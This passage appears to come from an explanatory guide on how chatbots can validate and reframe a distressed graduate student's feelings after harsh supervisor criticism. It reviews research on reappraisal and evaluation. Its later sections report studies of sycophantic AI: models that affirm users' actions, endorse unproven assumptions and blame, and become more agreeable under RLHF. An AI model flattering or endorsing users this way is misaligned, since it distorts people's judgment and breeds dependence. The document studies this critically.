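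If the supervisor is harsh every week, the chatbot should respond differently. One harsh meeting could be a bad day or a fair critique that felt brutal, but a weekly pattern makes mistreatment much more plausible. "Maybe your supervisor is just trying to push you" would then be a risky reframe, because it could help the student put up with something they should report. The chatbot should ask whether other people get the same treatment, and whether the student trusts a second supervisor or someone else in the department. It could also suggest keeping a dated record of what happens.

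The chatbot can still offer one reframe: "Being criticized like this every week doesn't show whether you can do research." This disputes the student's self-blame while leaving their objection to the supervisor intact. The student may have very little power, and if controllability were the only consideration, that would favor learning to see the meetings differently. But the findings on discrimination and abuse are a good reason to put truth first and look for someone who does have power over the supervisor. The chatbot should not call the supervisor a bully, since it has heard only the student's account.

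For the student who has just lost their place, intensity and readiness mainly affect when the chatbot should offer a reframe. Reappraisal may eventually suit this situation better than the original one, because the student may not be able to reverse the loss. But "This could be the start of something better" would be a terrible first reply. The chatbot could instead write, "I'm so sorry. That's a huge thing to take in. Is anyone with you tonight?" Asking whether anyone is there also helps it judge whether the student needs human help quickly.

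The evidence for waiting isn't strong, since neither Rimé's claim about readiness nor the research on intensity shows how long a listener should wait. A better argument is that the student loses fairly little if the chatbot delays a reframe by a day, whereas a reframe that feels dismissive could end the conversation. But an appeal deadline may pass while the student is too upset to look for it. So before the conversation ends, the chatbot should ask whether the letter gives a date for appeals, and leave writing the appeal for the next day if there is time.

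## Composing and delivering a reframe

Suppose the chatbot has acknowledged the student's hurt, learned that the supervisor mainly objected to how the draft was organized, and decided that a reframe would help. It then has to write the reframe, which is the implementation stage of Gross's extended model.

### Two ways to change the meaning

A reconstrual is a different reading of the facts, such as "Most of those comments were about how the draft is organized, and people usually fix that in revision." A repurposing keeps the facts but changes the goal, for example, "The meeting went badly as a chance to impress the group, but as a way to find out what's wrong with the draft, it gave you what you needed."

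A reconstrual can be false, so the chatbot needs to know what the supervisor said before offering one. A repurposing is less likely to be factually wrong, but it only works if the student cares about the new goal, and it can easily sound like an order to be grateful.

*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* predicted that repurposing would raise positive emotions more, because it usually draws attention to something good. Both kinds of reappraisal raised them, but repurposing did clearly better on only one of three measures. So there is no general reason to prefer repurposing for cheering someone up, and what the student cares about is probably a better guide.

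### Aiming at one appraisal

People who appraise the same event differently may need different reframes. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people after a breakup, a man who feels guilty because he blames himself and a woman who feels angry because she thinks her partner treated her unfairly. Reminding the man that a relationship takes effort from both people could help him, but it would do little for the woman, who already blames her partner.

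A reframe can aim at one such judgment at a time. The table gives three that the student might be making.

| Appraisal | What the student might think | A reframe aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "It's my own fault for showing them something so bad." | "Some of those problems are hard to see until another person reads the draft." |
| Control | "It'll be the same next week, whatever I do." | "You can't control your supervisor's tone, but you could fix the two biggest problems by then." |
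| Self-worth | "I'm not cut out for this." | "The group saw one draft. They didn't see how good you could get at writing them." |

In the message, the student expresses only the judgment about self-worth. Replying "It wasn't your fault" would be kind but wouldn't address that judgment. People don't choose how much talent they have, so the student could agree completely and still feel unfit for research.

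Zhan and colleagues turned this idea into a method for language models. They wrote a set of principles, called a constitution, for each of six appraisals: whether people caused the situation, whether they can control it, whether they can deal with its consequences, whether they can cope emotionally, whether it deserves more of their attention, and whether it fits their values. The model either wrote a separate reply for each appraisal or wrote one reply and revised it for each appraisal in turn. In some versions, it first had to identify the person's appraisals. The principles for dealing with consequences focus on the person's competence, which is close to self-worth, but none of the six appraisals matches it exactly.

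The researchers tried this on Reddit posts about anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19. Four psychologists rated a mix of human and machine replies, including on a 10-point scale for how well each followed the principles. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.88 on that scale when given only a general request to help the person reappraise, and 8.31 when it identified the appraisals first and then revised its reply for each one. Replies by a doctoral student in psychology averaged 5.79, and the most popular Reddit comments 2.75. On a 5-point scale for empathy, GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.31 with the general request and 4.25 with the full method, compared with 3.79 for the doctoral student and 2.00 for the Reddit comments.

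The 10-point scale favors the guided model because it was given the principles, which the Reddit commenters had never seen. The empathy ratings are a fairer comparison, but they also came from psychologists, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether they felt better. It's also unclear whether the highest-scoring kind of reply would suit someone in distress, because it covered six appraisals and a student who has just typed two unhappy sentences may take in only one.

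### How good are a model's reframes?

Around the same time, *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations* (Li, Herderich and colleagues) compared GPT-4 with people trained in reappraisal, in a series of studies with 3,740 participants. Participants judged GPT-4's reframes to be more effective, empathic and novel than about 80% of those written by humans. To illustrate the task, *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) gives the example of a friend who offers to buy someone a birthday dinner and then forgets. A helpful reply might be that she "probably had a busy week", and that the offer alone shows she cares.

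According to *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, an earlier version of the same research, paying people to write better reframes made them spend longer on the task but didn't close the gap with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did better than human writers when participants described situations from their own lives and rated the replies they got. People thought less of a reframe if they knew an AI had written it, but GPT-4 still did better.

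These ratings measure how effective a reframe seemed, and Batenburg and Das found that such ratings can have little to do with how people feel afterwards. The birthday example also shows a weakness of testing reframes on invented stories. Nobody knows whether the friend had a busy week, so nobody can object to that explanation. But if a chatbot tells the student that the supervisor was probably having a bad day, the student may remember the supervisor laughing with everyone else five minutes earlier.

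*Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes their attempts to explain why GPT-4 wrote better reframes than people. Reframes that stayed closer in meaning to the situation got better ratings, but GPT-4's were no closer than people's. GPT-4 also used more complex language, but complexity only weakly predicted quality. These findings only partly explain GPT-4's advantage. The most useful one for anyone writing a reframe is the link between better ratings and staying close to what the person described.

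In a large 2023 field study, Sharma and colleagues tested a tool that used a language model to help people find the flaw in a negative thought and suggest alternatives. *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) reports that emotions became less intense for about two thirds of users, and that a similar share found the tool helpful for overcoming the thought. These percentages don't show how many people would have felt better without the tool. Sharma and colleagues also developed models that could control how specific or empathic a reframe was.

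### What makes a reframe usable

*Crisp* (2025), a paper on training models for supportive conversations, lists five qualities of a good reframe: it should be actionable, specific, empathic, positive and rational. It gives "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer" as an example of a specific reframe, whereas "I'm going to succeed" would fit almost any problem. For the student, a specific reframe would be "One badly organized draft doesn't show that you can't do research" rather than "You'll be fine."

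Other findings support most of this list. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), specific, actionable guidance improved support from both people and AI. Zhan and colleagues' psychologists marked replies down for vague suggestions and a lack of practical steps. They also found replies that assumed details that weren't in the post, which is a particular danger when a chatbot has only two sentences to work with.

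The benefit of positivity is less certain. *Crisp* suggests that a very positive reframe may do more for mood and motivation, but some participants in *Rewriting the Self* had the opposite experience. In that study, 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a stressful situation, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in the first person from a more constructive point of view.

Negative affect fell by an average of 0.61 points on a 5-point scale, and emotional intensity fell by 1.39 points on a 10-point scale. The study had no comparison group, and participants had just spent several minutes writing about something stressful, so some of that distress might have faded anyway. Participants' sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points on a 5-point scale. Part of that drop was inevitable, because they were comparing a machine's text with one they had written.

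Participants' complaints are more informative than the averages. One objected to the word "commit" because it sounded too certain to say out loud. Another, who couldn't visit family because of visa problems, dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". A third said the reframe was so positive that it was "making my dark side seem even darker". A fourth wanted several options and said they would reject a single instruction.

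This suggests a modest reframe for the student, who is much more likely to believe "This draft has problems you can probably fix" than "Every setback makes you stronger", even though the first is duller.

### Validation and questions, separately and together

Validation might make a reframe easier to accept. Li and Shih tested this with 1,208 US employees, who described an incident at work that had made them angry and then discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model only offered reappraisals, and in others it also validated the person's feelings. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 0.92 points on a 7-point scale without validation and by 1.18 with it, a difference of about d = 0.2. The difference was almost the same among people who believed they were talking to a human expert. General negative affect fell less, by 0.31 without validation and 0.39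 with it, and that difference could easily be chance.

Li and Shih instructed the model to validate a feeling by saying that it shared the feeling, for example that it felt a bit hurt too, which goes well beyond saying that the feeling is understandable. The experiment can't show whether a plain acknowledgment would have worked as well, and a chatbot has good reason to avoid claiming feelings it may not have.

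Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, tested validation and questions separately and together. The 389 participants were adults who could read Chinese, most of them students aged 18 to 25. Each person imagined one of four situations: doing badly in class, waiting for a reply to a message, being asked for major revisions, or hesitating while speaking in public. Each situation came with a negative thought. The one about revisions is very close to the student's: "The feedback means my work is poor and I am not competent."

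Participants rated how much they would believe the thought and how bad they would feel, both on 7-point scales. They then read one of four kinds of reply and gave the ratings again. Liu and colleagues had drafted several versions of each reply with the chatbot DeepSeek, then selected and edited the final texts.

- The *neutral* reply made general remarks about stressful thoughts.
- The *empathic* reply said that the feeling was understandable.
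- The *questioning* reply asked what evidence supported the thought, what else could explain the event, and which parts were fact and which were inference. Cognitive therapists call this Socratic questioning.
- The *combined* reply validated the feeling and then asked such questions.

Participants also rated how preachy, pressuring, disrespectful or overly challenging the reply felt ("resistance" in the table). Finally, they wrote a more balanced thought of their own. Two coders, who didn't know which reply each person had read, scored these thoughts from 0 to 3.

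| Reply | Fall in belief | Fall in negative affect | Resistance (1–7) | Quality of own reframe (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Empathic | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Questioning | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.02 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

Adding questions to validation lowered belief in the thought by a further 0.42 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the change scores, about 0.45, gives d = 0.94, which is large. Dividing it by the larger standard deviation of the final belief ratings gives d = 0.56, which is a better figure to compare with experiments that measured people only once. The extra reduction in negative affect was only 0.09 points (d = 0.28) and wasn't statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

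Adding validation to questions mainly reduced negative affect, which fell by a further 0.32 points (d = 0.94), while belief fell by a further 0.23 (d = 0.51). Validation also made the questions less irritating. Questions without validation provoked more resistance than any other reply, including the neutral one, although their resistance score of 3.41 was still below the middle of the scale.

Questions alone reduced belief in the negative thought more than validation did, but reduced negative affect less. This fits the process model poorly, because if emotions follow from appraisals, the reply that weakened the thought more should also have made people feel better. Perhaps irritation at the questions canceled out part of the benefit. Validation may also have changed a different appraisal by telling people that their reaction was normal, which could have reduced self-blame, one of the four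 feelings they rated.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to real conversations. Participants responded to items such as "I would feel anxious", so they were predicting their feelings about an event they hadn't experienced. That may be why validation did so much better here than sympathy did in Nils and Rimé's study, where sympathy left people no less upset. Participants also had no reason to defend a thought that Liu and colleagues had given them, whereas the student came up with "not cut out for this" and may have believed it for months. Participants who had just read a question about the evidence for a thought could also easily guess that they were supposed to believe it less.

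Two researchers had also checked every reply for tone and content, so a chatbot writing its own replies would probably be less consistent. The combined reply always put validation first, so the results can't show whether the order matters. Liu and colleagues measured everything in one sitting, so we don't know whether the thought would have been as convincing the next morning.

### Supplying a reframe or asking for one

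A listener can supply a new interpretation or ask questions that lead the person to find one. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*. Their chatbot took 100 employees of a large technology company through 11 questions about a stressful situation and never suggested a reframe.

The chatbot's first seven questions covered the event, the most troubling thought, and the feelings and behavior that followed from that thought. The eighth was whether the event justified such strong thoughts and feelings. The last three prompted people to see the event as a challenge instead of a threat, look for opportunities in it, and consider how this new perspective might change their future reactions. Stress about the situation fell by an average of 0.29 points on a 5-point scale, but there was no control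 group. Participants found that the structure helped them organize their thoughts, though some thought the chatbot sounded scripted. They disagreed about how long the conversation should be.

A chatbot talking to the student should probably leave out the question of whether the event justified the strength of their reaction, because the student could easily take it as a hint that they are overreacting. Liu and colleagues' questions are safer because they are about the evidence for the thought and don't challenge the feeling.

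One reason to ask the student is that they know what happened at the meeting. They are also more likely to accept an interpretation they came up with themselves, and they may get better at reappraising without help. Batenburg and Das think their results suggest that reappraising for oneself also makes people less dependent on how others respond.

However, questions require effort from someone who may have little to spare. If a chatbot asks, "What other perspectives could you take?" and the student can't think of any, the student may take that as confirmation that there aren't any. Supplying a reframe avoids this problem. Sahi and colleagues also found that a friend's reappraisal of a picture had a stronger lasting effect than a person's own.

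The two approaches can also be combined. In *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2026), 20 people looked at unpleasant photographs and described a more hopeful version of each aloud. They felt less negative when an image generator turned their description into a picture than when they only described it. The participants supplied the new meaning, and the AI only made it more vivid. A chatbot could do something similar in words by helping the student develop a half-formed thought such as "I suppose the data section was okay."

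These studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them which approach works better. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to ask first and offer a possible answer only if the student gets stuck. It should make that answer easy to reject, for example by saying, "One possibility is that the draft was rushed and your research is fine. Does that fit, or not really?"

### Four replies to the student

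The following replies to the student's message illustrate the difference wording can make. They are invented and untested. The first deflects.

> Don't let it get to you! Everyone gets criticized sometimes. Want some tips for a stronger draft?

"Don't let it get to you" is an instruction to stop having the feeling, and in experiments, trying not to feel an emotion didn't help. "Everyone gets criticized sometimes" resembles a reframe, but the student never doubted that and is worried about what this criticism implies about them. The offer of tips is situation modification, which could be useful later but changes the subject now.

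A reply that only validates would be much kinder.

> That sounds really painful, especially with the whole group watching. Most people would be shaken by it. You can tell me more if you'd like.

The opening acknowledges the hurt without naming an emotion, and mentioning the group shows that the chatbot has taken in what happened. The next sentence tells the student that their reaction is normal, which may reduce any shame about being so upset. The invitation lets the student decide how much more to say. The reply doesn't endorse the idea that the supervisor behaved badly or that the student is unfit for research, but it also leaves "not cut out for this" unchallenged, so any relief may not last.

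A reply that only reframes goes straight to the appraisal.

> One bad meeting doesn't show whether you can do research. Your supervisor was probably tough on you because they believe in you. Now you have time to fix the problems before you submit.

The opening sentence is a reconstrual aimed at self-worth, and it's safe because it would be true whatever the supervisor had said. The sentence about the supervisor's motives is also a reconstrual, but the chatbot made those motives up, which would be especially risky if the supervisor is a bully. The final sentence is a repurposing, because in it the chatbot judges the meeting by how much it helps the finished work. This assumes the comments were useful and there is time to act on them. Even if all of this were right, the student might feel the chatbot had skipped over the worst part of their day.

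The fourth reply validates the feeling and then invites a reframe.

> That sounds really painful, especially with the whole group watching. I wasn't there, so I can't tell how fair the criticism was. What did your supervisor say was wrong? I wonder if it was about this draft, or about whether you can do research at all.

It opens with the same validation. The chatbot then admits what it doesn't know, so it doesn't side with either the supervisor or the student. It asks for evidence with the question about what was wrong, which the student can answer from memory without having to come up with a new perspective while upset. The last sentence introduces the distinction the reframe depends on, but lets the student decide which side the comments fall on. This makes it less pushy than "It was only about the draft", and it can't turn out to be false.

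The reply is also much shorter than Liu and colleagues' combined texts, which averaged 128 words in English. The shorter length seems appropriate for answering a two-sentence message, although it may make the reply less effective.

The chatbot's next message depends on the student's answer. If the student says, "She said the argument jumps around and the methods section is too thin," the chatbot can complete the reframe by saying, "Those are both problems with the draft, and you can fix them. Did she say anything about you?" If the student instead says, "She said I don't have the mind for research," the criticism was about the student, and the chatbot should drop the idea that it was only about the draft. It could say, "That's a harsh thing to hear from someone whose opinion matters so much. Has anyone else who knows your work said something different?" This reply questions whether the supervisor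 is right without denying what she said.

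## Checking whether a reply helped

Suppose the student reads the last of those replies and answers, "Thanks, that helps." Monitoring, the final stage of Gross's extended model, means finding out whether it did. The student may feel less ashamed, or may just like the chatbot or be polite. People who evaluate chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale, because ratings of replies are the easiest data to collect but reveal little about how users will feel a week later.

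### What counts as help

At least six different outcomes could count as help.

| Outcome | A question for the student | When to ask | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | "How helpful was that reply?" | Right after it | Approval of the reply |
| Feeling heard | "Did you feel understood?" | Right after it | Closeness to the listener |
| Negative affect now | "How bad do you feel at the moment?" | Before and right after | Relief |
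| Belief in the thought | "How sure are you that you're not cut out for this?" | Before, right after, and a week later | The appraisal |
| Affect when the event comes back to mind | "Picture the meeting again. How bad does it feel?" | Before, and a week later | Recovery |
| Later coping | "Have you revised the draft or talked to your supervisor?" | A month later | What the student does about the problem |

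Whether a user liked a reply or felt heard doesn't measure relief or recovery. In Nils and Rimé's study, viewers tended to see more benefit in talking to a sympathetic listener, even though sympathy hadn't lowered their distress. Belief in the distressing thought is harder to classify as a measure of either. In Liu and colleagues' study, questions weakened belief in the thought more than validation did but eased the feeling less, so it makes sense to measure both belief and feeling.

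Coping needs its own measure too, because a student who feels better a week later may simply be avoiding the group meetings.

### What friend and therapist prompts change

Ratings of helpfulness would be more useful if people could tell when a reply reinforced someone's reading of events. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts, split between venting forums and advice forums. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist.

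Two other language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviors, each from 0 (absent) to 4 (strong). Chi and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measures that rise and fall together, and found that the behaviors fell into three groups.

- *Soothe* combines validating the person's feelings, calming them down and affirming their worth.
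- *Reframe* combines offering another interpretation, giving general psychological explanations and disagreeing with the person about who is to blame.
- *Endorse* combines agreeing with the person's unproven assumptions, agreeing with them about who is to blame and raising the emotional intensity.

Endorse and Soothe had a correlation of only 0.04, which is good evidence that validation and endorsement are separate and that a chatbot can be warm without taking sides. The endorsing behaviors were also less common, appearing in 19% to 40% of replies, while each soothing behavior appeared in at least 80%.

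The table shows how far each persona moved the scores from those of GPT-5.6 with no instruction, in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. These shifts are fairly small. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist grew to 0.43, so length doesn't explain the gap.

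The friend's replies were no more emotionally intense than the therapist's, but they agreed with unproven assumptions more often, by 13 percentage points, and with blame more often, by 7. A reply can therefore sound calm and still endorse what the person said. Venting posts also drew more endorsement than advice-seeking posts, by 0.31 standard deviations. The student's message has no question and reads much more like venting, so a model is more likely to agree with it.

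Chi and colleagues then asked 94 US adults to each read one post with its three replies and look for the same nine behaviors. Two clinically trained raters had already scored 60 of these replies. By majority vote, the untrained raters caught 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsing behavior that both trained raters had marked. They also rated the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend persona, 2.78 for the therapist persona and 2.73 for no persona.

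The 60% comes from only 30 instances, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The untrained raters also missed a third of the reframing. Endorsement was hard for the experts too. Their agreement on it was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. This may be because a rater who has read only one side of a story can't easily tell an unproven assumption from a fact.

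More importantly, Chi and colleagues never measured any user's distress. The people who wrote the posts didn't see the replies, and the raters judged replies written to strangers. The study also covers only the first reply in what might have become a long conversation. So the study establishes that endorsement is common and easy to miss, but whether endorsement leaves people more upset is still unknown.

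### Scoring the replies to the student

The table applies Chi and colleagues' scoring guide to the four replies from the section on composing a reframe. Each score is the average rating of the three behaviors in the group. None of the four endorses anything, so the table includes a fifth reply that does.

> No wonder you're hurt. Your supervisor was completely out of line, and clearly wanted to humiliate you.

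| Reply | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Validates | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reframes | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Validates and invites a reframe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Endorses | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The validating reply scores 3 points for emotional validation and 0 each for calming the student down and affirming their worth, so its warmth score averages 1.0. The endorsing reply gets the same score for "No wonder you're hurt", so warmth alone doesn't distinguish the two. But the endorsing reply also scores 3 points each for stating a motive as fact, condemning the supervisor and intensifying the emotion.

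These scores are subjective, and another rater's could easily differ by a third of a point. A strict rater might give the validating reply a point for emotional intensity because it invites the student to keep talking about the meeting. The scores are low partly because the guide gives high marks for elaborate techniques, which don't fit into three or four sentences.

Oddly, the deflecting reply and the reframing reply get the same rating under the guide. "Everyone gets criticized sometimes" counts as a weak reframe and as a general statement about people, even though it misses what the student is worried about. The reframing reply makes up a motive for the supervisor, who is supposedly being tough out of faith in the student. The guide doesn't penalize this because the student never believed it, so the reply wasn't agreeing with an assumption of theirs. An evaluator would need to check separately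 whether a reply is true and whether it addresses the right thought.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

Researchers call an AI *sycophantic* when it agrees with or flatters users even if they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, with human advice-givers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. On Reddit posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

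Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On 7-point scales, those who talked to the approving AI felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In their letters to the other person, 75% of the disapproval group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the approval group. Yet people rated the approving AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

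The risk for the student would be that the chatbot sides with them against the supervisor. The student might then feel wronged and be less willing to go back and ask what the comments meant.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI, though, so their results can't separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of disapproving. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, and a single conversation with the sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of what Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving AI pushing people to reconsider.

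Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults, most of whom had 12 conversations with an AI about personal problems. People who used the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood after their conversations than people who used the neutral one, but their general emotional well-being was no different. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). This resembles relief without recovery, although the trial didn't measure how people felt when they remembered a particular event. The sycophantic AI also became almost as attractive a source of advice as friends and family, which raises the question of whether people could come to depend on chatbots.

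Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a third set of conversations about real conflicts, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues showed some of their 2,610 participants a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). People who saw the banner trusted the chatbot a little less, but they felt just as understood and just as much in the right as those who didn't see it, and were no more willing to make amends. An evaluator who asks "Do you trust this chatbot?" could therefore be reassured by a skeptical answer from someone whose judgment the chatbot has already changed.

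### Why training on approval favors endorsement

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward the chatbot learns to maximize. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this makes a model agree with false beliefs more often, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

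In the idealized version they analyze, training changes the probability of each possible reply like this:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Here β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. When β is small, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, but when β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to make it more common.

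An invented example shows how a mild preference grows. Suppose a model sides with the student against the supervisor in 30% of its replies, and each of those replies gets 0.5 more reward than any other. With β = 1, the share rises to 0.3e^0.5 ÷ (0.3e^0.5 + 0.7), or 41%. With β = 2, it rises to 54%. If the model had almost never sided with the student at first, the share would still be very small.

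Raters seem to prefer endorsement more when the problem is their own. Chi and colleagues' raters, who were reading about strangers, liked the friend and the therapist about equally, so ratings like theirs would neither reward endorsement much nor discourage it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI on a problem of their own, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points to studies in which more agreement did not bring more trust.

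Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from rising during training. The penalty is meant for false beliefs, so it is harder to apply to distress than to facts, because nobody in the conversation can establish whether the supervisor meant to humiliate the student. A crude penalty might also discourage validation. But a developer who measures Soothe and Endorse separately should be able to reduce endorsement without making the chatbot cold, since the two barely correlate and the therapist persona raised one while lowering the other.

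### A fair trial of two replies

None of these studies followed distressed people from a chatbot's reply until they next thought about the upsetting event. A trial that did could compare validation alone with validation plus a reframe, since chatbots most often have to choose between those two.

The researchers would recruit people who were still bothered by something upsetting from the past few days. Each person would describe the event to the same chatbot, which would follow one of two sets of instructions chosen at random. The two sets should produce replies of about the same length. Trained raters should score a sample of the replies with Chi and colleagues' guide to confirm that the two groups differ in reframing but are similar in soothing and endorsement.

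The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the test's *power*). For d = 0.3, this gives about 175 people per group. An effect of 0.3 is a reasonable target because it is somewhat larger than what Li and Shih found for adding validation to a chatbot's reappraisals and smaller than what Nils and Rimé found for a friend's reframe. The formula also matches the sample size in Ibrahim and colleagues' test of warning labels, which recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15.

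Small trials can reliably detect only large effects. With 20 people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, and several of the experiments on listeners had groups of roughly that size. Trials also need to allow for dropout. About 16% of the people talking to an AI dropped out during the three-week trial, and at that rate researchers would need to recruit around 208 people per group to finish with 175.

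Evaluators should choose one main outcome in advance: how bad the event feels when people deliberately bring it to mind a week later. By then the student has probably seen the supervisor again, and has less reason to give the answer that seemed expected in the chat. Evaluators should also measure relief, belief in the thought and feeling heard straight after the reply, mainly to see whether any of them predicts the later rating. If feeling heard predicted it well, they could use that measure instead, which is much easier to collect.

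A month later, the researchers could ask people what they had done about the problem. If it involved a conflict, they could also use Cheng and colleagues' questions about who was in the right and whether to make amends. To test whether either kind of reply is better than just writing about the event, they could add a third group that described the event and got no reply. This would require another 175 people.

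### When talking keeps the distress going

During a conversation, a model has to use what the student writes to judge whether a reply helped, because a rating given a week later would come too late. A student who keeps writing is not necessarily getting better.

*Co-rumination* is excessive talk about problems between two people, usually friends, who go over the same events, speculate about what might go wrong, encourage each other to continue, and dwell on how bad it feels. According to *Problem Talk in Adolescence*, it is associated with friendships that grow closer and also with more symptoms of anxiety and depression later on. This makes co-rumination hard for the people doing it to notice, because the conversations feel like what good friends do.

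Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, separated co-rumination from ordinary talk about problems in a study of 579 Finnish schoolchildren. Those who co-ruminated more had closer and more satisfying friendships (a standardized coefficient of 0.20) but also more symptoms of anxiety and depression (0.22). Those who had more classmates to discuss problems with also had better friendships (0.19), but slightly fewer symptoms (−0.12). So the harm seems to come from how people talk about a problem, and having someone to tell may even be protective.

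These are correlations, and anxiety may well be what leads teenagers to co-ruminate. Results for adults are also more mixed. In a representative sample, *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found that people who co-ruminated more were more anxious and less lonely, but no more depressed or stressed. The most practical finding for a listener comes from research cited in *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. Co-rumination makes people feel worse during the conversation itself, particularly when neither person tries to move toward distraction or solving the problem.

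A chatbot that ends every reply with "Do you want to tell me more?" encourages the student to keep talking about the problem, as a co-ruminating friend would, and it will do so for as long as the student keeps typing. This isn't quite co-rumination in the original sense, because the chatbot has no problems of its own to share.

Simulated conversations give the worry some support. Researchers from Oxford, University College London and the UK AI Security Institute had language models play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. According to the University of Oxford, they scored every exchange for risk, whereas most evaluations judge a single answer. The project's summary, *SIM-VAIL*, reports that risk usually built up over several turns, and that warm or validating replies could reinforce a user's particular vulnerability. Goichman-Magril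 reports that when the researchers replaced one reply at the point of escalation with a more measured one, the rest of the conversation improved. Nobody knows how well these findings apply to real people, or to a student with no mental illness who is upset after a bad afternoon.

### Signs that a model should change course

Malamut and Andrews's questionnaire includes items on whether friends keep discussing a problem after they both know all the details, and whether they talk a lot about the bad things that might follow. Both are easy to adapt into signs a chatbot could look for.

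- **The student retells the meeting without adding anything new.** Asking for more detail will probably only prolong this. The chatbot could say, "We've been over the meeting a few times and it still hurts. Would it help to look at one of the comments, or to leave it alone for tonight?"
- **The predictions spread.** If the student moves from a bad draft to a failed degree to a wasted life, the chatbot should go back to what the supervisor said about this draft.
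- **The wording becomes more absolute.** Chi and colleagues found more all-or-nothing language in people's venting posts than in the same people's requests for advice (d = 0.66), and less tentative language. A change from "obviously" to "maybe" could therefore be encouraging, though they compared separate posts and didn't track changes within a conversation.
- **The student rejects a reframe or ignores the same question twice.** The chatbot should drop it, since a third version of the same idea is unlikely to succeed.
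- **The chatbot's own replies have become harsher about the supervisor.** It should correct itself openly: "I said your supervisor wanted to humiliate you, but I can't know that from here."

The last of these is easy to overlook because the student will probably not object. To notice it, the model has to reread its own replies as well as the student's messages, and compare its latest reply with its first.

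Gratitude isn't on the list because it can mean many things. The chatbot can get a slightly better answer by asking, "When you picture the meeting now, does it feel any different from when you first wrote to me?" Researchers running a trial would ask a similar question a week later, although the student may still answer out of politeness. If the student comes back the next day, the chatbot can ask again before offering anything new. "I still feel sick when I think about it" would mean that yesterday's relief has worn off, and any relief from repeating the same comfort will probably wear off too.

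## When to turn to human help

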